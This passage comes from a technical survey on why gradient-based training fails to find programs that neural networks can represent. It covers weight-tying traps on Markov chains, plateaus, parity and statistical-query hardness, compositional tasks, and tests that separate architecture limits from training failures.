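stays constant throughout training. The starting weights therefore determine the whole curve along which a run can move. The data determine only which way it goes and where it stops. No curve crosses $w = 0$, because $\log|w|$ grows without bound there, so a run that starts with a positive $w$ keeps a positive $w$.

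That already rules out many starting points when $p+q$ is above 1, since all the global minima then have $w$ below $-0.71$. Every run that starts with $w \ge 0$ ends at $e = 0$. If $w$ starts between $-0.71$ and 0, the run reaches a global minimum only if

$$|e| > \sqrt{w^2 - \log|w| - \tfrac12(1+\log 2)}$$

For a run starting at $w = -0.5$ to succeed, the embedding $e$ must start above 0.31. This threshold rises to 1.21 at $w = -0.1$ and 1.75 at $w = -0.02$. If $w$ starts below $-0.71$, the run succeeds from any nonzero $e$.

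The formulas give the following endpoints for four starting points, first for a chain that usually alternates and then for one that usually repeats.

| Start $(e, w)$ | End, $p=q=0.9$ | Loss | End, $p=q=0.1$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | (0, 0.099) | 0.693 | (1.53, 0.66) | 0.325 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | (0, −0.101) | 0.693 | (2.10, −0.001) | 0.325 |
| (1.5, 0.1) | (0, 0.011) | 0.693 | (1.89, 0.34) | 0.325 |
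| (1.5, −0.1) | (1.24, −1.39) | 0.325 | (2.10, −0.01) | 0.325 |

The second row shows why small weights fail on the alternating chain. At the start $\Delta$ is slightly positive. Shrinking $e$ or making $w$ more negative would reduce it, but only the second leads to the best program. The slope for $e$ is about 49 times as steep as the slope for $w$, so $e$ shrinks first. The slope for $w$ is proportional to $e^2$, so it vanishes along with $e$, and $w$ has moved only from $-0.1$ to $-0.101$ when training stops.

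In the last row the network starts with a loss of about 1.28, almost twice the loss at the trap, because its direct path strongly predicts repetition. Its embedding shrinks to 0.89 while $w$ falls past $-0.71$, and then the embedding grows again. So a low starting loss is a poor predictor of where the run will end.

For $p+q$ below 1, the runs follow the same curves in the opposite direction. A small embedding grows, and the run reaches a global minimum. Local minima also exist here, at $e = 0$ with $w$ below $-0.71$, but small random weights start far from them. This explains why the training runs in *Attention with Markov* got stuck only when $p+q$ was above 1. Starting points with a negative $w$ and a large enough $e$, like the one in the last row, lead to a global minimum for either kind of chain, so choosing one could avoid the local minima without knowing $p$ and $q$.

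### The full network and untied weights

Makkuva and colleagues tested the remedy on the full one-layer transformer, with $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$. When they started from the usual small random weights, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the final loss matched that of the worse program. When they instead started with every entry of the embedding at 0.5, every entry of the first feedforward matrix at 1 and every entry of the second at $-1$, training reached the best possible loss. The machine and the data were the same in both cases, so the whole shortfall in the first run was a training gap.

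The stuck networks in the earlier paper also match the theory's predictions. The vector shared by the embedding and the output had shrunk to a length of about 0.01, and the network predicted a 1 with the same probability after either symbol.

In these experiments, the worse program's loss was only slightly higher than the optimum. With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$, the program that ignores its input has a loss of 0.666 nats and the optimal program has a loss of 0.619, a difference of 0.047. A test that accepts any network within 0.05 nats of the optimum would therefore accept one that ignores its input. The difference always equals the mutual information between neighboring symbols, which measures how much one symbol reveals about the next, and it shrinks to zero as $p+q$ approaches 1.

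Untying the weights removes the local minimum. If the output has its own vector, the direct path contributes the product of two separate numbers instead of a square, so its contribution can be negative. Giving the two numbers small values of opposite sign lowers the loss, which makes the former local minimum a saddle point. The linear-attention network whose convergence Zhang and colleagues proved also relies on a product of two separate numbers.

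In Makkuva and colleagues' experiments, the untied networks always reached the best loss, whatever $p$ and $q$ were. The tied networks can also run the best program, so on this task the only drawback of tying is that training can fail to find it.

### Traps and plateaus

Adding a second layer also helped, even with tied weights. The loss of the deeper networks first plateaued at the level of the worse program, as in the one-layer runs, but after some more steps it dropped to the optimum.

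Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, studied a longer plateau. They drew a new Markov chain for every sequence, so the network has to estimate the switching probabilities from the sequence itself. Suppose there are $k$ possible symbols, symbol $i$ has led to another symbol $N_i$ times so far, and $c_{ij}$ of those times the next symbol was $j$. A nearly Bayes-optimal program then gives $j$ the probability

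$$\frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

after symbol $i$. A simpler program ignores the order and counts how often each symbol has appeared.

A two-layer transformer without feedforward networks can run the better program. Its first layer copies the previous symbol to each position. Its second layer attends to the positions that followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol, which lets it count the symbols that came next. During training, the loss fell quickly to the level of the simpler program, barely improved for a long time, and then dropped close to the Bayes-optimal level. Ten runs with different random seeds all left this plateau, though at different times.

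Learning the simpler program seems to delay learning the better one. When Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains in which the symbol frequencies carry no information, the long plateau disappeared, and the networks learned faster even when tested on the original chains.

Later theory explains why training slows down there. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studies networks that have so far learned to use only the last few symbols, although the next symbol depends on more of them. If small changes to the weights also affect the predictions only through those last few symbols, the gradient depends only on the average error for each possible sequence of those symbols. That average is zero once the network makes the best predictions it can from them, so the gradient vanishes even though better predictions exist. In a simplified two-layer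 transformer, the gradient vanishes exactly only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. With ordinary weights, a small gradient remains. The theorem describes the loss near these points but not how long training stays there.

A trap and a plateau look the same on a loss curve until the plateau ends, because the gradient is close to zero in both. In Makkuva and colleagues' experiments, the loss even flattened at the same value for the one-layer and the deeper networks.

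The simplest way to tell a plateau from a local minimum is to keep training. If the loss eventually drops, the run was on a plateau. If it doesn't, the cause remains unclear. When Edelman and colleagues trained a one-layer version of their network eight times longer, it stayed at the level of the simpler program. It could have been in a local minimum or on a still longer plateau, or perhaps no one-layer network does much better.

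*Attention with Markov* reports a similar, unexplained failure. When each symbol depended only on the symbol two places earlier, transformers of every tested depth predicted only the overall symbol frequencies, with or without weight tying. A single-layer transformer succeeded when each position could attend to at most about the last 50 symbols, but failed with a window of 100. The largest window that worked shrank as layers were added. There is no proof that the failed runs had reached a local minimum, and they may have been on a plateau that lasts beyond the 8,000 training steps.

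Trying other random seeds can help too. If ten runs get unstuck at different times, as in Edelman and colleagues' experiment, they were probably on a plateau. But ten runs that stay stuck are weaker evidence than they seem, because the usual initialization starts them all close to zero. On the alternating chain, training from nearly anywhere in that region leads to the trap. Varying the size and signs of the starting weights as well as the seed is more informative.

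Training can also start from weights known to solve the task, as in the test proposed for the hand-coded adders. This can rule out the machine's limits as the cause of the stuck runs (a later section discusses this for multiplication). It doesn't show whether the ordinary run stopped in a trap or on a plateau, because it doesn't examine the place where that run stopped.

To tell a saddle point from a local minimum, a researcher can add small random changes to the stuck weights and resume training. Near a saddle point, most such changes let training escape, though perhaps slowly. In the trap on the alternating chain, at $w = -0.1$, the embedding shrinks back to zero after any change that leaves it below about 1.21. The researcher can also measure the curvature of the loss. A direction in which the loss curves downward rules out a local minimum, but finding no such direction doesn't prove that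 the point is one. At the trap, the loss curves upward as $e$ changes but is completely flat as $w$ changes, and curvature alone can't determine what happens along a flat direction.

### Students with too few neurons

Weight tying caused the trap in the Markov example, but training can also settle on a worse program without it. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023), in *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, trained small networks to imitate larger ones. The larger network, the teacher, has one layer of $k$ units and computes

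$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma(v_j \cdot x)$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth S-shaped function called erf. The vectors $v_j$ have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the inputs are standard normal. The student has the same form but only $n$ units, fewer than $k$, and each unit has an adjustable output weight. It can't match the teacher exactly, so there is an architecture gap, and the question is how the student should divide up the work.

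A student unit can copy one teacher unit, or it can stand in for a group of them by pointing in their average direction. Şimşek and colleagues proved that every arrangement of this kind, with each student unit at its best setting for its own group, is a critical point. Among those arrangements, the best has $n-1$ units copying one teacher unit each and the last unit averaging all the others. If that unit has to stand in for $m$ teacher units, the squared error is

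$$\frac{2}{\pi}\left( m \arcsin\tfrac12 - m^2 \arcsin\tfrac{1}{2m} \right)$$

In one example, a student has 4 units and its teacher has 12. If each student unit averages three teacher units, the total error is 0.162. If three student units each copy one teacher unit and the fourth averages the remaining nine, the error is 0.134. If all four student units each copy one teacher unit, leaving the other eight unrepresented, the error is 2.67.

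Şimşek and colleagues then simulated gradient flow from 20 random starting points for each combination of sizes. The result depended on the ratio $n/k$:

| Student size $n/k$ | Where the runs ended | Compared with the best copy-and-average program |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.46 | All at the best copy-and-average program | The same |
| 0.46 to 0.6 | Some there, some at a near-copy program | The near-copy program is worse |
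| 0.6 to 0.75 | All at a near-copy program | Worse |
| Above about 0.75 | All at a near-copy program | Slightly better |

In the near-copy program, each student unit approximately copies a different teacher unit, with small adjustments that partly make up for the missing ones.

Between 0.6 and 0.75, all 20 runs reach the same program, but it is not the best one. The formula gives weights for the same machine with a lower loss, so the runs have a training gap. They have no sample gap, because the simulations use the exact population loss. Below 0.46 the runs also all reach the same program, which may be optimal. Şimşek and colleagues conjecture that it is when $n/k$ is small enough. Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that a network has reached its best program.

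They suggest choosing the starting weights based on the ratio of student size to teacher size. A student much smaller than its teacher should start with $n-1$ copies and one average, and a student nearly as large should start with copies only.

### How far these proofs reach

The Markov-chain results differ in scope. The proof that a local minimum exists when $p+q$ is above 1 covers all the weights of a tied one-layer transformer without layer normalization. The map of the basins covers only the two-number version, under gradient flow, with the output constant kept at its best value. When Makkuva and colleagues added a third number for attention, they proved that every run still converges to a critical point and found a similar conserved quantity, but they could not derive the basins. For the full network, the evidence that small random weights lead to the trap comes from experiments with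 a few values of $p$ and $q$.

The student-network proofs also depend on normally distributed inputs, a teacher whose vectors are at right angles, and the erf function. With ReLU, gradient flow ended near similar arrangements, but these are no longer exact critical points. Real training takes finite steps on random batches of data, which can carry a run out of a shallow basin that gradient flow would never leave.

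Small changes to the architecture matter as much. In the Markov experiments, untying two vectors or adding a layer was enough to let the networks escape the bad local minimum, so a proof that one architecture has such a minimum is weak evidence about a similar architecture. Makkuva and colleagues leave the theory of deeper networks open.

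## Programs that exist but that gradient methods cannot find efficiently

Unlike the Markov-chain task, some tasks are hard to learn for reasons that don't depend on a particular architecture. A small network can do them perfectly, but families of training methods would need far too many steps or examples to find the weights. A program is *learnable* by a given kind of training if the number of examples and steps it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, for instance as $n^3$ rather than $2^n$.

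### What a learning guarantee assumes

Russell and Subramanian included one theorem on learning in their 1995 paper. The program is again a sequence of decision rules, but now the designer has to learn the rules from experience. For each running time, a learning algorithm returns a rule whose quality is within $\epsilon$ of the best rule with that running time. It also returns an estimate of the rule's quality, which is off by at most $\epsilon_q$. The designer then picks the sequence of rules that looks best according to the estimates. Theorem 7 states that with high probability the resulting program $l$ satisfies

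$$V(l_{opt}) - V(l) \le \epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$$

The designer's program falls short of the best program by at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$. The proof replaces each rule in the best program with the learned rule that has the same running time. This lowers the program's value by at most $\epsilon$, because the loss in value is a weighted average of the losses in the rules' qualities. The designer may still choose a different sequence if it overrates that sequence by $\epsilon_q$ and underrates the good one by $\epsilon_q$, which lowers the value by at most another $2\epsilon_q$. If the rules are within 0.03 of the best and the estimates within 0.01, the program falls short by at most 0.05.

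The theorem assumes that the language of rules is *agnostically learnable*. In *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994) set out to drop almost all assumptions about where the correct answers come from. The learner has a fixed set of candidate programs, none of which has to be right, and must return one that is nearly as good as the best candidate. If the candidates are all the programs a machine can run, the learner has to come close to bounded optimality.

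Russell and Subramanian require only that the number of examples grow polynomially, and they don't mention the learner's running time. For neural networks, having enough examples is the easy part. By a standard bound, if there are $K$ candidates, then

$$n = \frac{2}{\epsilon^2} \ln \frac{2K}{\delta}$$

examples are enough. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the candidate with the fewest errors on that sample has an error rate within $\epsilon$ of the best. A network with 1,000 weights of 8 bits has $2^{8000}$ settings, and about 1.1 million examples are enough for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$. That keeps the sample gap small, but someone still has to find the setting with the fewest errors, and the number of settings has 2,409 digits.

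The usual definition is stricter because it also requires an efficient algorithm, as the tutorial *Agnostic Learning* notes. Under that definition, Theorem 7 gives a much stronger guarantee, but its premise is hard to satisfy. Kearns and colleagues already had some negative results, and for neural networks the premise fails in general.

### Hardness for tiny networks

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest studied a network with $n$ binary inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit is on if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights classify a given list of examples perfectly. A fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for the traveling salesman problem and many others for which no fast method is known.

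Their proof turns a puzzle into a training set. The puzzle is to divide some items into two groups so that no set on a given list falls entirely within one group. With items 1, 2 and 3 and the sets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the solution is to put item 2 in a group of its own. The training set has a negative example for each item (100, 010 and 001) and positive examples for the listed sets (110 and 011) and for 000. Suppose the output is on only when both hidden units are on. These two hidden units then classify all six examples correctly:

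$$-x_1 + 3x_2 - x_3 > -\tfrac12, \qquad 3x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3 > -\tfrac12$$

Each item in the first group turns off the first unit, and item 2 turns off the second. If a listed set fell entirely within one group, it would turn that group's unit off too, and the network would misclassify it. So weights that classify every example correctly exist exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Blum and Rivest add six more examples to rule out other ways of using the output unit.

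This result is about the worst case. Unless P = NP, any polynomial-time training algorithm fails on some training sets, but it may work on the ones people care about. Changing the architecture can also make the problem easier. Training a similar three-unit network, whose output unit computes exclusive-or, is also NP-complete. But a single unit that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can fit any examples that this network can fit, and linear programming finds its weights quickly.

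Exact real weights make the problem harder still, as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That decision problem defines the class $\exists\mathbb{R}$, which most researchers believe is harder than NP. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow proved this hardness for specially wired networks in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021). Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues extended the result to ordinary networks with two inputs, two outputs and one layer of ReLU units in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022). Some of their training sets contain only whole numbers but can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) notes that the problem might not be decidable for some other activation functions.

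Much of this extra difficulty disappears when the machine uses a fixed number format, because a computer can then quickly check any proposed weights. Bertschinger and colleagues point out that their result doesn't rule out good heuristics, and that a network with more hidden units than data points can fit any consistent data. Their theorem concerns training error and doesn't directly tell us about performance on new data.

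Letting the learner return a larger network does not avoid these difficulties if secure cryptography exists. In that case, as Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, no efficient algorithm can learn every function that networks of polynomial size compute. A network can hold a secret key in its weights and compute a function that looks random to anyone without the key, so learning such functions from examples would break the encryption.

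### Parity

The hardness results so far apply to every algorithm, but parity is hard for gradient descent even though an ordinary algorithm learns it easily. The input is a string of $n$ random bits, and the label is 1 if the bits in a hidden subset of positions have an odd sum. With $n = 30$, there are $2^{30}$ possible subsets, or about a billion.

A small network can compute any one of these functions. If $s$ is the sum of the relevant bits, then

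$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2) - \dots$$

alternates between 0 and 1 as $s$ increases. For a subset of $k$ positions, $k$ hidden units are enough.

Finding the subset is also easy with Gaussian elimination, because each example is an equation. Suppose there are three bits, and the inputs 110, 011 and 010 have labels 1, 1 and 0. The last example shows that position 2 is not in the subset, and the other two then show that positions 1 and 3 are. The method works for any $n$ and usually needs only slightly more than $n$ examples.

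Gradient descent gets very little from the same examples. Let $h(x)$ be the label, written as $+1$ or $-1$, and $f(x)$ the network's output. With loss $\tfrac12(f-h)^2$, the slope for a weight $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \mathbb{E}\left[f\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[h\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\right]$$

Only the last term depends on the hidden subset. It measures how strongly the function $\partial f/\partial w$ correlates with the parity of that subset. Any two different parities agree on half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and one function cannot correlate strongly with many of them. The squared correlations of $\partial f/\partial w$ with all $2^n$ parities add up to $\mathbb{E}[(\partial f/\partial w)^2]$, so their average is that total divided by $2^n$.

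Adding this up over all the weights gives a bound that Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved:

$$\mathrm{Var} \le \frac{G^2}{2^n}$$

The variance is the average squared distance between the gradient for one subset and the mean gradient over all subsets. $G^2$ is an upper bound on the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output. The result holds for every architecture and every setting of the weights.

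For $n = 30$, the gradient for a typical subset differs from the mean by at most about $G/2^{15}$, or $0.00003\,G$. The gradient from a single example varies by roughly $G$, so detecting the difference would take on the order of a billion examples. For $n = 50$ and $G = 1$, the difference is about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, which is less than the rounding error of a 32-bit floating-point number close to 1.

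Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer of $10n$ ReLU units, which is wide enough to represent every parity. Accuracy fell as $n$ increased, and around $n = 30$ the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable training time. The difficulty comes from not knowing which subset of the bits determines the label. If the label is always the parity of all the bits, a suitable recurrent network can learn it.

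The variance bound is strong evidence, but not proof, that stochastic gradient descent fails. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the gradients from individual examples still depend on their labels, so the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from those gradients.

### Statistical queries and what they leave out

To prove that a method fails, theorists restrict how it can use the data. A *statistical-query algorithm* chooses a function of the input and label, with values between $-1$ and 1, and receives the function's average over the data distribution, with an error of up to a tolerance $\tau$. It never receives individual examples. Gradient descent on the population loss with limited precision fits this description, because each entry of the gradient is such an average.

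Kearns proved that these algorithms cannot learn parities efficiently. With a tolerance of $\tau = 0.01$, at most $1/\tau^2 = 10{,}000$ parities correlate with any one query strongly enough to change the answer by more than $\tau$, so in the worst case each query rules out at most 10,000 subsets. An algorithm then needs more than 100,000 queries to be sure of the subset for $n = 30$, and more than $10^{14}$ for $n = 60$.

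The lower bound covers every architecture and loss, and every choice of starting weights that doesn't depend on the hidden subset. It doesn't cover Gaussian elimination, which uses individual examples. It also concerns an unknown function from a large class, because a designer who knew the function could start training at the solution. This distinction matters less with random starting weights, which treat all input positions alike, so a network that fails on randomly chosen subsets also fails on a typical fixed one.

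Gradient methods can fail in this way even without bad local minima. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, studied tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs by multiplication along the branches of a tree and can represent any parity. They proved that whenever such a network can represent its target exactly, every local minimum with the smallest possible weights is a global minimum. The difficulty can come from very flat saddle points. Near a half-learned parity of $n$ bits, the loss falls at most as the distance moved to the power $n/2$. For $n = 30$, moving the weights by 0.1 would lower the loss by at most about $10^{-15}$, up to a constant factor.

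### When only a few bits matter

If the hidden subset has only $k$ positions, there are far fewer possibilities, and the statistical-query lower bound drops to roughly $n^k$. For example, thirty bits have 4,060 subsets of size three.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary training comes close to this bound on small problems. They trained many kinds of networks on parities of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. For every combination of network and parity problem, at least 20% of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at some learning rate. The simplified transformers needed batches of at least 16 examples.

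In a million trials, no run finished much earlier than the others, as some would have if the networks were guessing at random. Barak and colleagues trace the success to a small difference between the gradients for relevant and irrelevant inputs. With bits written as $\pm1$, the gradient for an input weight depends on the label multiplied by that input. This product is a parity of $k-1$ bits if the input is relevant, because the input cancels out, and of $k+1$ bits if it is irrelevant. A hidden unit usually correlates more strongly with the shorter parity, so the relevant weights change slightly faster from the start.

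The loss curve doesn't show this progress. In an idealized network, the error rate is at least 49% for almost all of the time before gradient flow succeeds. A run that seems stuck at chance may therefore be close to a solution.

The computation required still grows quickly with $k$. For $n = 1{,}000$, $n^k$ is $10^9$ at $k = 3$ and $10^{30}$ at $k = 10$, and the measured scaling got worse on larger problems. The *reachable set* of a training procedure contains the programs it finds with non-negligible probability within a stated budget. On this evidence, a parity of three bits out of 30 is in the reachable set of ordinary training with 100,000 steps, while a parity of 15 bits out of 30 almost certainly isn't.

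### Networks built to learn anything

Gradient descent can learn parity with a specially built network. In *On the universality of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that stochastic gradient descent using one example at a time can match any efficient learning algorithm. They build a network of polynomial size whose starting weights encode the learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination for parity. The gradient steps store information from the examples in the weights, and the network runs the algorithm on it. The starting weights don't depend on the hidden subset, and the construction tolerates small errors in the weights.

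However, someone has to build the learning algorithm into the network first. Training then carries out a known method instead of discovering one, and Abbe and Sandon acknowledge that there may be no practical reason to train a network this way.

Learning a program can also take a larger network than running it, so a machine just large enough to run the best program may be too small to learn it. Abbe and Sandon cite a theorem by Raz which implies that a network with far fewer than $n^2/\log n$ connections of limited precision cannot learn parities from polynomially many examples, although it can represent them. For $n = 30$, the subset of inputs that defines a parity takes 30 bits to write down, but finding it by Gaussian elimination requires storing 30 equations, which takes about 900 bits.

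Goel, Kakade and colleagues (2022), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms*, designed a network that doesn't need a particular learning algorithm built in. It reuses a small set of weights at every position and in every layer. A short learning program corresponds to a fixed number of weights, so random starting weights have a fixed chance of encoding it, whatever the size of the input. The procedure restarts until a run does well on held-out examples. The random restarts find the learning algorithm, and gradient steps only supply it with data. Goel and colleagues say that the constants are much too large for practical use.

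Abbe, Kamath and colleagues showed that what gradient training can learn depends on batch size and precision. Suppose training averages the gradients over a batch of $b$ examples, so that each example contributes a share of $1/b$, and then rounds the average to a multiple of $\rho$. If $\rho$ is small enough that $b\rho < 1/8$, a specially built network can extract individual examples from the averages and match any efficient learner. If $b$ is much larger than $\log(n)/\rho^2$, rounding hides the individual examples, and training can do no more than a statistical-query algorithm.

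With $\rho = 1/1024$, for example, a specially built network can learn parity from batches of fewer than 128 examples. With batches of many millions, the statistical-query limits would apply again. The theorem only shows that some suitable network exists, so it doesn't imply that an ordinary network with random weights can learn parity from small batches.

### Composition in transformers

Transformers have a similar problem with chains of facts. Suppose a text says that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, a model has to combine the text with something it must already know, that a quarterback plays football. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, turned this into a mathematical task:

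$$f(\sigma, x) = \sigma_k \pi_k \cdots \sigma_2 \pi_2\, \sigma_1 \pi_1 (x)$$

Each $\sigma_i$ and $\pi_i$ is a permutation of $N$ items. The $\sigma_i$ are in the input and change with each example, while the $\pi_i$ are hidden, so the network has to store them in its weights.

A transformer can compute $k$ steps in sequence with $\log_2 k + 1$ layers, so 16 steps take five layers. The first layer works out the result of one step from every possible starting point. The second layer joins steps into pairs, the third joins those pairs into groups of four, and so on.

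Learning the task from its final answers is much harder. Wang and colleagues prove that a statistical-query algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or exponentially high precision as $k$ grows, although about $kN \log N$ examples are enough in principle to determine the hidden permutations.

A short calculation shows why partial knowledge is of so little use. Suppose a network has learned every hidden permutation correctly for a fraction $a$ of the items. Because the $\sigma_i$ are random, its accuracy is

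$$\frac1N + \left(1 - \frac1N\right)\left(\frac{Na - 1}{N-1}\right)^k$$

With five items, of which the network gets three right in every permutation, the accuracy is as follows.

| Steps $k$ | Accuracy | Advantage over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40 points |
| 2 | 40% | 20 points |
| 4 | 25% | 5 points |
| 8 | 20.3% | 0.3 points |
| 16 | 20.001% | 0.001 points |

Improving one permutation has almost no effect on the loss for 16-step examples, so the gradient gives almost no guidance, whereas every improvement lowers the loss noticeably for one-step examples.

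Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent needs only polynomially many examples if training starts with easier examples that take one step, then moves on to two, four and so on. Mixing all the lengths from the start also works, because later layers receive no useful gradient until an earlier layer has learned its step, so the layers still learn in order. The proofs use attention-only transformers whose value matrices already have the right form, and training takes one large gradient step per layer.

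An experiment with a more standard transformer, trained with Adam, agreed with the theory. The transformer learned the four-step task when trained on 100,000 examples with one, two and four steps, but failed when trained only on four-step examples. As with MicroAdder's carries, a better choice of examples let training find the program without any change to the network.

Labels for intermediate results can help in the same way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave networks several images, each showing a line, and trained them to determine whether the number of lines with a certain slope was odd or even. The networks learned much faster when training also used the slope of each line. With only the final answer, they made no visible progress once each example contained enough images.

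### Tasks in which no small part of the input helps

The lower bounds for parity and composition concern a large class of functions. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a measure that applies to a single task. A task's *globality* is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with how often each token occurs, reveal a non-negligible amount about the answer.

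The main example is the cycle task. The input lists the edges of a graph, which is either one cycle of $2n$ points or two separate cycles of $n$ points. The network has to predict whether two given points are connected. Any $n-1$ edges look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least $n$. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task for $n \ge 7$ in 100,000 steps, each with 512 new examples. Transformers whose depth grows logarithmically with input length can solve it with the right weights.

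Abbe, Bengio and colleagues conjecture that ordinary transformers with random starting weights can efficiently learn to beat chance on a task if and only if its globality stays constant as the input grows. They proved the "only if" half for a variant with three cycles, assuming gradient descent on the population loss. A chain of thought can remove the barrier if training supplies suitable intermediate steps, but not if training rewards only the final answer. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) still describes the general claim as a conjecture.

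Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, study the random weights from which training starts. They count how many single-bit changes to an input would change a function's output. For the parity of all the bits, every change does. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function for which, on many long inputs, few or no single-bit changes would change the output. The weights that compute parity at every length have zero volume, so random starting weights miss them. The same holds for a function that only returns the first bit of the input.

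That does not prove that training cannot reach such weights, since the best weights for linear attention also have zero volume and gradient flow converges to them. The theorem concerns weights that work for all input lengths at once, so it is less informative about a network that only has to handle 20 bits. Kövér and colleagues did find that the bias persists after training, and that transformers reliably learn to tell whether most bits are ones, a function that their theorem doesn't rule out.

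Requiring a program to work on inputs longer than those in training can also reduce what is learnable. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) describes a theorem by Kraus and colleagues about transformers with chain of thought. With hand-set weights, these transformers can simulate any computer program. But under the theorem's assumptions about learning, they can only learn and extend to longer inputs functions in $TC^0$, the class that also contains every function a constant-depth transformer can compute in a single pass.

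### Applying the theorems to a particular network

Worst-case theorems give little reason to expect failure on an ordinary task. Furman and colleagues argue that because networks learn practical targets so well, those targets must have some property that worst-case ones lack.

A hardness result is relevant to a training run when the run matches its assumptions. The parity and composition results assume an unknown target from a large class, labels only for the final answer, and starting weights that contain no information about the solution. They also depend on batch size and numerical precision. The problem must also be large enough, because a bound that grows as $2^n$ is no obstacle when $n = 10$ and there are only 1,024 subsets.

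A researcher can also check whether partial solutions do better than chance. Inputs of 30 bits have 4,525 parities of one, two or three bits. With 10,000 examples, a correlation of 0.05 between one of these parities and the label would be easy to distinguish from chance. Such a correlation means that the task isn't a pure parity of many bits and that gradient descent has a partial solution to start from. Training may still fail to find the rest of the solution, and a task without such a correlation may still be easy.

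If a task closely matches the theorem's assumptions, the theorem helps identify the cause of a shortfall. Suppose a wide enough two-layer network stays at chance on a parity of 15 hidden bits out of 30. The ReLU construction shows that the best program makes no errors, so the architecture gap is zero, and with unlimited fresh data the whole shortfall is a training gap. The theorem also explains why more random seeds are unlikely to help but easier examples might. For a task such as multiplication, where the match is less clear, researchers have to find the cause by experiment.

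Good performance on a task that looks hard also needs checking. In another experiment by Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, a transformer had to determine whether two points were connected in a random graph with 24 points and 24 edges. It reached more than 80% accuracy after about 2,000 steps. Further tests suggested that it relied on shortcuts, such as how many edges each point had, instead of following paths. The cycle task removes that shortcut by giving every point the same number of edges.

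## Telling an architecture's limit from a training failure

Small transformers trained in the ordinary way fail to multiply two four-digit numbers. No known theorem settles whether the architecture or the training is at fault, so researchers have to find out by experiment. Finding better weights for the same architecture, like the hand-set weights discussed earlier, proves that a failed run fell short of the best program. No number of failed runs alone can prove that better weights don't exist.

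The shortfall is the sample gap plus the training gap. One can tell the two apart by comparing the failed program with the better one on the failed run's training examples. If the better program also does better on these, the run failed to fit its own sample. If it does better only on new examples, the run may have overfitted.

The test that needs the least compute compares existing runs. The next test trains the same network in a different way. The tests that need the most compute require a larger trained network to supply either the training targets or the starting weights.

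### Comparing a network with a smaller one it contains

A 56-layer network can compute any function that a 20-layer network of the same kind can, because 20 of its layers can copy the smaller network while the other 36 pass their input on unchanged. Its lowest possible training error is therefore no higher than the smaller network's. If its training error is higher than the smaller network's after both are trained, training has not found its best program.

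He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* that adding layers to an image classifier can raise its training error. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, their 56-layer network had a higher training error than their 20-layer one. On the larger ImageNet collection, a 34-layer network had a higher training error than an 18-layer one throughout training, and its validation error was 28.54% compared with 27.94%. Training for three times as many steps did not solve the problem. The gradients had a healthy size, and He and colleagues conjectured that such deep networks converge extremely slowly.

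"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" then adds shortcut connections, which carry the input of each pair of layers past them and add it to their output. A pair of layers now only has to output zero to pass its input on unchanged. With no extra weights, the 34-layer network's validation error fell to 25.03%, while the 18-layer network stayed at about 28%. Because shortcuts change the architecture, this result shows only that a 34-layer network with shortcuts can be trained to reach 25.03%, not that the plain one could. For the plain 34-layer network, the comparison proves only that it could match the 18-layer network's training error.

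The test has to compare training errors, because a larger network can do worse on new examples by overfitting. Kaiming He and colleagues trained a 1,202-layer network with shortcut connections that had a test error of 7.93% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.43% for a 110-layer one. The two networks had similar training errors, so the difference looks like overfitting.

The larger network must also be able to compute everything the smaller one can. A transformer with more attention heads at the same width normally has smaller heads, so it may be unable to copy a transformer with fewer. If the larger network does better, as it usually does, the test is inconclusive for both networks, and it doesn't show that the smaller one has reached its limit.

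### Changing the training: the multiplication experiment

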